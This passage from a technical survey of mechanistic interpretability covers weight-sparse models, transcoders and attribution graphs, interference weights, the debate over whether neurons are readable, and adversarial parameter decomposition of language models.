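Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could explain up to 20 to 30 per cent of the weights whose removal noticeably worsens predictions in the sparse models, and 0 to 3 per cent in the dense ones. Part of this gap arises because dense models have few such weights. The sample from Pythia-70m contained none, because dense networks spread computation over many weights that each have little effect. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, but did not change the ranking of the four models.

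These functions predict when a weight matters, but not what it does. Knowing that a weight matters at "import" doesn't tell us which next tokens it makes more likely, so even a complete set of these functions wouldn't form a program that could replace the model. Most of the important weights also remain unexplained. Some may have a simple role that the functions can't express, since in practice the functions rarely look beyond two or three neighbouring tokens.

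### What readability costs

Gao and colleagues found a trade-off between capability and readability. With the total number of weights fixed, forcing more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, because each neuron then had fewer connections and training could place those connections in more positions. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

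Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the other circuits. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but conclude that sparse models will probably never approach the efficiency of dense ones.

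They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. For comparison, GPT-2 small, from 2019, has over 100 million weights.

Limiting active neurons instead of weights appears to carry a much smaller penalty. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained small five-layer models on children's stories. Each MLP in the main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute at each token. The paper measured readability by having a language model describe each sampled neuron, then use the description to guess which passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for chance.

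The dense model needed only an eighth as many MLP neurons to reach that loss. In general, though, the trade-off was mild. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required MLPs about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. Individual predictions also had compact circuits. For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons, with a median of 12, reproduced at least 95 per cent of the probability the model gave its prediction. But these circuits explain single predictions, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits cover a whole task. The design also leaves the attention layers dense. The same trade-off between active neurons and MLP width may not hold for a model that writes software.

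### Does a readable model explain the one people use?

Explaining a specially trained network doesn't by itself explain the network a company has deployed, unless the company deploys the readable version instead. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) offers a partial way to do this, using extra training to make an existing model's attention sparse without raising its original loss. Circuits in the modified model use fewer components, but the MLPs stay as they were. Cost makes fully weight-sparse models almost impossible to deploy at the frontier. The post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls the need to train a new model "a downside of our approach", which the researchers accept because the circuits are so clean.

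Findings from a sparse model therefore need to carry over to dense ones. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, and the failure on long lists appeared in both. This makes a shared mechanism plausible, but two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons, just as two circuits can compute XOR in different ways.

Gao and colleagues try to connect the two more directly with bridges. They take a trained dense model and train a sparse one alongside it. Before every attention layer and MLP, one small translator converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another does the reverse. The translators are trained to be accurate. Hybrids that begin in one model and finish in the other are also trained to match the dense model's predictions.

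The researchers then tested whether an edit to a readable channel in the sparse model carries over to its dense partner. They gave a four-layer dense model code containing a double-quoted string. In the sparse model, they chose the channel that records the type of quotation mark and calculated the change that would make it indicate a single mark. They translated this change into the dense model's activations, which sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, they altered a channel that indicates whether a line should end in a colon, as `while True` does and `return True` does not. The dense model became more likely to add a colon after `return True`, though the effect was weaker.

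These results show that the two models represent some of the same information in ways that a translator can connect, but not that the dense model computes or uses that information through the same circuit. An edit to the quotation-mark channel could work even if the dense model detects the opening quotation mark in a different way. The evidence also covers only two hand-picked channels in one small model, and Gao and colleagues call it preliminary. A more demanding test would use the sparse circuit to predict new failures in the dense model, or to identify which of the dense model's own connections to ablate.

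It is also unclear how sparse a faithful account of a dense model can be. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, 2026) rewrote a one-layer model as direct connections between readable features, and the helpful connections alone outnumbered the model's original weights.

Other methods avoid a second model by starting from the dense weights. Parameter decomposition, for example, splits them into simple pieces. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way left about a third as many nonzero weights and gave a loss of 3.90. Fine-tuning the remaining weights lowered the loss to 3.44. A model trained from scratch to be equally sparse reached 3.45, using more than 100 times as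 much text.

This method takes far less compute than sparse training and stays closer to an existing model. But the fine-tuning rewards predicting text well rather than matching the original GPT-2, so the replacement may compute its predictions differently from the model it should explain. The factors are also much denser than the matrices in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices.

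## Reading language models through neurons and learned features

To explain an ordinary language model without retraining it, researchers must first choose which units to analyze. Neurons are the obvious choice, but many of them respond to inputs that look unrelated, so since about 2023 most researchers have used features found by training a second network. In late 2026, several groups argued that neurons are much more readable than the field had assumed. A program written in terms of neurons would describe the model itself rather than the approximation that learned features provide.

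### Replacing layers with transcoders

The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. It approximates a model's activations as a combination of features from a long list, only a few of which are active at a time. The features are often easy to name, but the autoencoder doesn't explain how the model computes them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out that each feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, so a circuit that passes through an MLP can become too large to study.

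A transcoder imitates the MLP instead. It receives the same input x as the MLP and predicts the MLP's output, using a wider hidden layer in which only a few units are active. Each of these units, or features, has one vector that it reads with and another that it writes:

```
activation[i] = relu(dot(read[i], x) + bias[i])
output = sum over i of activation[i] * write[i]
```

Suppose feature i in one layer writes to the residual stream and feature j in a later layer reads from it. Ignoring normalisation, i's direct contribution to j is activation[i] × dot(write[i], read[j]). Only the activation depends on the text. Researchers call the dot product a virtual weight and can calculate it without running the model.

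### A graph for one prompt

In 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* applied this idea to an 18-layer language model by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's features reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers and can run on new text. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's only about half the time.

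To explain a single prompt, the method goes through these steps:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, the divisors in its normalisation steps and the output of every MLP.
2. At each layer and token, subtract the transcoder's output from the true MLP output. The difference is the error term. Adding it back makes the replacement model agree exactly with the original on this prompt.
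3. Hold the attention patterns and divisors fixed, so that each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms.
4. Draw a node for every token, active feature, error term and likely output, draw an edge for every contribution, and prune the weak ones.
5. Suppress or activate features inside the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

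Anthropic's researchers used these attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help produce the answer "Austin". According to Neuronpedia, several groups have since built tools that draw such graphs for small open models.

The agreement in step 2 is exact by construction, so it isn't evidence that the graph is right. An error term has edges leading out of it but none leading in, because the transcoder doesn't explain how the model computed that part. These unexplained parts can matter a great deal. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that inserting the best sparse autoencoders of the time at one point in a language model usually made it predict text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation.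 Tracing a circuit requires substitutions at many layers. Bushnaq adds that a modest rise in loss can hide this damage, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

A graph for one prompt also leaves out whatever that prompt doesn't activate. In the XOR network with inputs 1 and 0, for example, neuron h1 has an activation of 1 and contributes 1 to the output, while h2 is inactive and doesn't appear. Someone with only this graph might conclude that the network counts ones, which is wrong when both inputs are 1. In a language model, because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what a head carried but not why it attended there. A later method published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to the graph. But each new prompt still needs a new graph, and making one requires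 running the original model, so the graph is a record of one run rather than a program.

### Connections that nobody wanted

Virtual weights look more like a program, because they connect every feature to every later one and hold for all inputs. But many of them do nothing useful. Suppose three features must share a two-dimensional residual stream. The model can at best space their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. A later unit that reads along the first feature's direction then receives 1 from that feature and −0.5 from each of the others, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. Those two extra connections may serve no purpose, but they are unavoidable when three features share two dimensions this way.

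A connection of this kind is an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had previously studied such weights in a toy model. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* identified them in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The transformer has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million weights. It has no normalisation, so the virtual weights are exact.

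The researchers fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to the MLP and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and possible next tokens. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and the model accepts 1,024 positions, so the table of direct connections from inputs to next tokens has 5,120 × 4,096 entries, or about 21 million. All the tables together have 331 million entries. The tables reproduce the model exactly when the transcoder's error term is added back, but the measurements below leave that term unexplained.

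One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The top-scoring tokens for the larger parts of the calculation look just as odd. They are "Mrs" for the direct path as a whole, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the MLP. The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

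### Which connections matter?

The study measures each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's predicted probabilities, for better or worse. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

For a weight w that points to a possible next token, effectiveness is ½w² times the average of s²p(1 − p), where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives that token. If s is 1, a weight of 1 pointing to a token with a probability of 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.125. A weight of 3 pointing to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045, because the token remains implausible even after the boost. The connection from "IN" to "utions" also has a large weight but points to an implausible token, so it has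 roughly a thousandth of the effectiveness of the strongest connections from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" to second place, behind "T".

Large weights can be informative. For example, the largest weights leaving a feature for Chinese text connect it to pieces of Chinese characters. But even a large weight that has an effect may mean little by itself. One feature responds to line breaks in code because attention signals that the surrounding text is code, while negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep the feature from responding to them. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but they don't show that it tracks position, because a second set of connections, which runs through attention, almost exactly cancels them.

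The researchers then removed virtual weights from the least effective upwards and measured the loss on new text, which was 3.38 before any removal.

| Virtual weights kept | Number | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |
| 1% | 3 million | large |

Most connections are therefore dispensable, but keeping 15 per cent of them still leaves about 17 times as many connections as the original model has weights. Keeping 1 per cent leaves roughly as many connections as weights, but the predictions are much worse.

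A better way of choosing which weights to remove would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness over a billion tokens, and even counting only the statistically clear cases, the share was in the tens of per cent. The most effective weights were almost all helpful, while helpful and harmful ones were mixed in the middle of the range. Keeping 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, a more lenient target, would need only about 2.4 per cent of the weights, or 8 million. However, this estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could do more damage.

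The researchers instead attribute the problem to the units. For example, the model might have a general rule that tokens ending words lead to tokens beginning new ones. Writing that rule as connections between individual tokens would take millions of entries.

Researchers originally drew a separate graph for each prompt to avoid interference. Each graph omits connections whose source is inactive on that prompt, which makes it readable but means it applies only to that prompt.

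### The case for neurons

Neurons are an alternative set of units that requires no training and leaves no reconstruction error. In most current language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it reads from the residual stream, one of which acts mainly as a gate. The product is the neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream. Researchers call strongly positive and strongly negative activations the neuron's two poles, and each pole can have its own meaning.

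*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questioned an earlier finding that circuits made of neurons are much larger than circuits made of learned features. Earlier comparisons had used the output of each MLP, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence then closed the remaining size gap between neuron circuits and circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

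Arora and colleagues mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B on incomplete sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like" and not "likes". They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four tasks and tested them on 40 new pairs. When they fixed all but about 200 neurons at their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. Fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of that preference. They also found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, as in the Dallas example. These circuits are good, but they depend on the input and run only inside the original model.

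In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made a much broader claim. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the examples that persuaded many researchers that neurons are tangled. The most famous was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

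Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the original network's last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of the new network's were. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, and larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to combine unrelated things in the same neuron, the smaller versions should have done so more.

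Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on how many weak activations are counted and what counts as one job, and Cammarata advises readers to treat them as tentative.

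### Measuring individual neurons

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more careful measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

The researchers first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations to zero on each run, which raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. If the original loss were 2, perplexity would rise by about 6 per cent. The damage is modest for such a large cut, but not negligible. They then traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped each neuron's activations by the job they do. Most neurons had a single job or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some had several unrelated jobs.

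AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the activation at each token. Where activations were strong, putting the predictions in place of an ablated neuron undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone.
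- **Writing new text.** The description was good enough for a model to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Writing new text is a convincing test because text based on a vague description would be unlikely to beat the best examples in such a large collection. Detection is an easier test to pass because a description as broad as "texts about American states" could do well against random text even if the neuron responded only to Colorado.

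Plausible names, including those for learned features, also need to be compared with a baseline. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistical tests showed apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. They cite reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions among their baselines.

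### What a neuron adds

A neuron can have a simple effect even when the inputs that activate it seem unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates for a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, the neuron adds "John". An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name.

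Shone and Dunlap read what a neuron adds using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a vector inside the model into related words. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

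The 1 per cent figure concerns what a neuron contributes in a given case. It doesn't resolve the older complaint that a single short description may not cover all the inputs that activate a neuron. But the output matters at least as much for recovering a program, because later layers receive only what the neuron adds.

The reading also depends on the lens used. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain that the J-lens averages measurements from many positions in the text, and some are noisy enough to corrupt the result. Their improved version works mostly by discarding the groups of activations that produce poor readings.

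### Superposition or related meanings?

*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to apparently unrelated things, without superposition. For example, features might lie at right angles to one another but not line up with individual neurons.

If superposition explains why one neuron detects several things, those things share the neuron only because they rarely interfere with each other. Knowing one would tell researchers almost nothing about the others, and they would have to untangle the network before they could study it. Cammarata proposes instead that a neuron starts by detecting one thing and then comes to detect related things, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination might seem arbitrary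 to someone who didn't know how it had developed.

There is also evidence against explaining networks through neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute this result to its architecture too, but that explanation would need a test like the one on InceptionV1.

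Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to reconcile much of the evidence. She expects models to compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that compression is more necessary in the stream and that compressing in both places would create too much noise. She also notes that parameter decomposition found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons.

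This seems the most plausible reading so far, and it means that even if neurons were readable, interference could still make the connections between them unreadable. Neurons connect to each other through the same crowded residual stream as learned features do. In Anthropic's one-layer model, interference appeared even in the direct connections from tokens to next tokens, where both ends are pieces of text that need no interpretation.

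### Replies to the neuron studies

Other researchers were interested in Cammarata's essay but had doubts. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it greatly changes the prospects for interpretability. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

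These estimates differ so widely partly because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons whose main function a person can name. Hilton's figure is about the computation as a whole, which could remain almost entirely unexplained even if people could name every neuron's main function.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results cover. Interpretability is supposed to warn of behaviour that developers have not yet seen, so the post proposes tests on new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and on prompts designed to defeat safety training. These are reasonable requests. A neuron with one job in ordinary text might do something else in a text that somebody wrote to exploit it.

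The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested whether neurons are sparse. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep at each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent, the increase Tigges and colleagues accepted. As models grew, the share of neurons needed fell, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the number needed rose in every family of dense models (here, those without separate experts).

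| Model family | Number of parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At one minute per neuron, someone working full time would need more than two years to read the 286,000 neurons behind a single token. Arora and colleagues found just 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, but their test measures only the model's preference between two forms of a verb, so neurons that affect both forms equally don't count. Preserving the whole prediction requires far more of the model.

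The post also finds that counting every active neuron makes Goodfire's model look somewhat less sparse. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but they also kept every neuron in an additional expert that is always on. Including that expert raises the share kept from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowers it to 12 per cent for the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, but inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this is true of Goodfire's model.

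None of this refutes the claim that most neurons have one main function. Sparsity and readability are different properties, so a model could use 286,000 neurons at once even if each had a clear meaning.

### From descriptions to a program

Even perfect descriptions of every neuron would not make up a program. In the XOR network, h1 counts the ones and h2 detects that both inputs are 1. These descriptions are exact when the inputs are bits, but they don't determine what the network computes. An output of h1 − 2×h2 gives XOR, h1 − h2 gives OR, and h2 alone gives AND. These three networks differ only in their connections, and in a language model the connections include most of the interference.

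Descriptions of MLP neurons also leave out attention, so they don't explain how information from an earlier word reached a neuron. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that researchers still lack a clear definition of which parts of a network make up one circuit, and a list of well-described neurons doesn't provide one.

The descriptions are also less precise than a program would require. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time both when a neuron fires and when it doesn't, and the neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand. The detector would raise about 50 false alarms for every real firing. The simulation in which predicted activations undid 73 per cent of the damage tested one neuron at a time, while all the others ran normally and supplied correct inputs to the rest of the network. If descriptions replaced every neuron, small errors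 in early layers could change what later layers received, much as happens when transcoders replace every MLP.

Even without this precision, descriptions can tell an investigator where to look. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons help auditors find hidden behaviours in modified models. But the descriptions are in English, so a computer needs something to interpret them before it can run them. Goodfire's tests used a language model for this. A program assembled this way could run without Qwen, but only by calling another neural network whose weights nobody has turned into a program.

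## Splitting a language model's weights into separate mechanisms

Parameter decomposition breaks a model's weights, rather than its neurons or learned features, into a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which the network needs on any one input. For example, a model might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over many neurons and several layers. If those weights form a separate mechanism, removing them should affect only text about the sky. Largely the same group of researchers, first at Apollo Research and then at Goodfire, developed three versions of the method between January 2025 and April 2026.

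### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers. The goal is to write this list as a sum of components, each a list of the same length. Each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be simple, involving few layers and few directions within a layer. The paper's attribution-based method estimates how much each component contributes by using the slope of the output with respect to the weights. It then keeps the *k* highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the output without the rest.

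The method was tested on three toy networks with known mechanisms. One compresses a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and then restores it. Each column of its weight matrix handles one number, and the method recovered these columns with a small error. It also worked on a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, and on one that spreads each function over several layers. But every component was as large as the whole network, users had to guess *k* in advance, and the method relied on slopes, which are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed.

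In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed all three problems. They split each weight matrix separately into much smaller pieces, trained a function to predict which pieces an input needs, and tested its predictions by removing random amounts of the others. Their method recovered the mechanisms of the same toy networks and of two harder ones that the earlier method could hardly handle.

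*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) moved on to transformers, recovering the expected two-step copying mechanism from a toy model with an induction head. Five of its six main attention matrices needed only one piece each. The sixth needed 11, probably because it carries the identity of the copied token, which could be any of 128.

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Suppressing the pieces that were active only on one athlete's name made the model much less likely to name his sport. With the golf piece suppressed, the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. But two sentences cover very little of what a language model does, and Christensen and Smith warn that training on so few can create new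 computations in the unused pieces.

### How the adversarial method works

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to apply the approach to a whole language model, apart from its embedding tables. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix W as a sum of C pieces and a remainder Δ:

```
W = u1 v1ᵀ + u2 v2ᵀ + ... + uC vCᵀ + Δ
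```

Each product u vᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the input with v, which determines what information the piece uses, and adds that multiple of u to the output. In the XOR network, both hidden neurons receive x + y before their biases, so one piece covers all four weights of the first layer. The dot product with v = (1, 1) gives the sum, and multiplying it by u = (1, 1) sends it to both neurons.

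As this example shows, a piece doesn't have to correspond to a neuron. A matrix can also have more pieces than rows or columns, which lets the method separate mechanisms in superposition. Unlike transcoder features, these pieces add up to the model's own weights.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the original model on some text and record the activations that enter each weight matrix.
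2. Pass these activations to a second neural network, the causal importance function. For every piece at every token, it outputs a score *g* between 0 (removable) and 1 (necessary). The remainder always has a score of 0.
3. Multiply each piece by a mask, m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a number between 0 and 1. A piece with a score of 1 always stays in full, while the mask of a piece with a score of 0 can take any value from 0 to 1.
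4. Choose the values of r in two ways, at random and by an adversarial search for values that damage the output as much as possible.
5. Run the model with the masked pieces in place of its weights and compare its predictions with the original's.
6. Adjust the pieces and the importance function to make the predictions more alike and the scores lower.

The ideal is that the output f stays nearly the same for every possible choice of r:

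```
W'(r) = m1 u1 v1ᵀ + ... + mC uC vCᵀ + mΔ Δ
f(x | W'(r)) ≈ f(x | W)
```

The comparison in step 5 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as the masked model gives less probability to tokens to which the original model gives high probability.

### Pieces that cancel

Suppose piece A adds 3 to the score for some next token and piece B subtracts 3. Removing either piece alone changes the score by 3, but removing both leaves it unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces together would miss their effects. If masks m_A and m_B scale the two pieces, their combined contribution is 3(m_A − m_B), which is zero only when the masks are equal. Both pieces must therefore count as important. Keeping only A in full isn't enough, because the score would still change whenever B's mask fell below 1.

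Testing with random masks reveals this error but underestimates its size. If both masks are uniformly random, the score changes by 1 on average, compared with 3 in the worst case. With thousands of pieces, the gap between the average and the worst case can be far larger. After training without the adversarial search, Bushnaq and colleagues found masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guesses.

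The strict requirement also rules out splits that are only lookup tables. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training passage, tune it to reproduce the model's output on that passage, and add one large piece to make the total correct. With only the piece marked as important switched on, this would reproduce every output perfectly but have no relation to the model's mechanisms. It fails when the other pieces can be switched on in any combination, because they interfere.

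For the same reason, explanations can be combined. If one set of pieces explains the model's output on one passage and a second set explains its output on another, the two sets together should give the right output on both. Researchers could then build up from explanations of single passages towards an account of the whole model.

But complete robustness is unrealistic. Suppose half of 100 unused pieces each add 0.1 to a score and the other half each subtract 0.1. Random masks typically change the total by about 0.3, but removing exactly the negative pieces raises it by 5. Some interference of this kind is unavoidable in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the search from exploiting it by making the search reuse its choices. These carry over from one batch of text to the next during training, and each piece's choices apply to every passage in a batch during testing.

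### The five penalties

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five penalties. Their weights are not directly comparable, because the penalties are on very different scales.

| Penalty | What it discourages | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Different predictions under the worst masks found | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | Different predictions under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Needing many pieces at one token | 0.0002 |
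| Frequency | Needing the same piece at many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | Large numbers in Δ | 10,000,000 |

For the third and fourth, let s be the sum of g^p for one piece over all N tokens in a batch. Then, adding over all pieces:

```
importance penalty = (1/N) * sum of s
frequency penalty  = (1/N) * sum of s * log2(1 + s)
```

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. When p is low, g^p is close to 1 for most scores above zero, so s becomes roughly the number of tokens that need the piece.

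The frequency penalty pushes training to put unrelated jobs in separate pieces. Suppose one piece does two jobs, each needed on 250 of 1,000 tokens, with no overlap. The total of s is 500 whether one piece does both jobs or two pieces do one each, so the importance penalty is the same either way. The sum in the frequency penalty is about 4,480 for one piece and 3,990 for two, so splitting the piece lowers this penalty.

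### Decomposing a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on the Pile, a large collection of text, and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. These matrices contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, and the rest are in the embedding table. VPD started with 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were still live at the end, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed about 205 of them per token.

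Each piece has at most 3,840 numbers, so the pieces for one token contain at most 790,000 in total, or under 3 per cent of the weights they come from. The full set of live pieces contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, so it is not a shorter description of the model. The split only reduces how much a person must look at for each token.

The table shows how well the model predicts new text when the pieces replace its weights. Every row after the first leaves out the remainder. The last column gives the pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

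| What runs | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance scores used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

This measure penalises small rises in loss heavily because the loss falls slowly late in training. A rise of 0.01 is equivalent to losing 18 per cent of the training compute. The version that keeps only pieces with some importance has a perplexity about 26 per cent higher than the original's, and it predicts no better than the original did after an eighth of its training. Much of what the model learned later is therefore missing from the short description.

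Few figures have been published for other methods. Bushnaq and colleagues cite one case in which a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, inserted at a single layer of GPT-4, recovered 10 per cent. VPD's 8 to 27 per cent compares well with this because it covers every layer, but VPD was applied to a four-layer model, which is much easier to decompose than GPT-4.

The researchers could easily have improved the results in the last four rows by training for them directly. They chose not to, because a decomposition can do well with one fixed choice of masks without reflecting how the model works.

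### How robust are the pieces?

The adversarial search improves its masks step by step, so more steps make the test harder. The masks can weaken each piece only as far as the importance function marks it unimportant.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that, on a geometric average, the tokens the original model predicts get a little under half their original probability. Guessing uniformly among the 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, removing supposedly unimportant pieces therefore makes the model far worse than uniform guessing.

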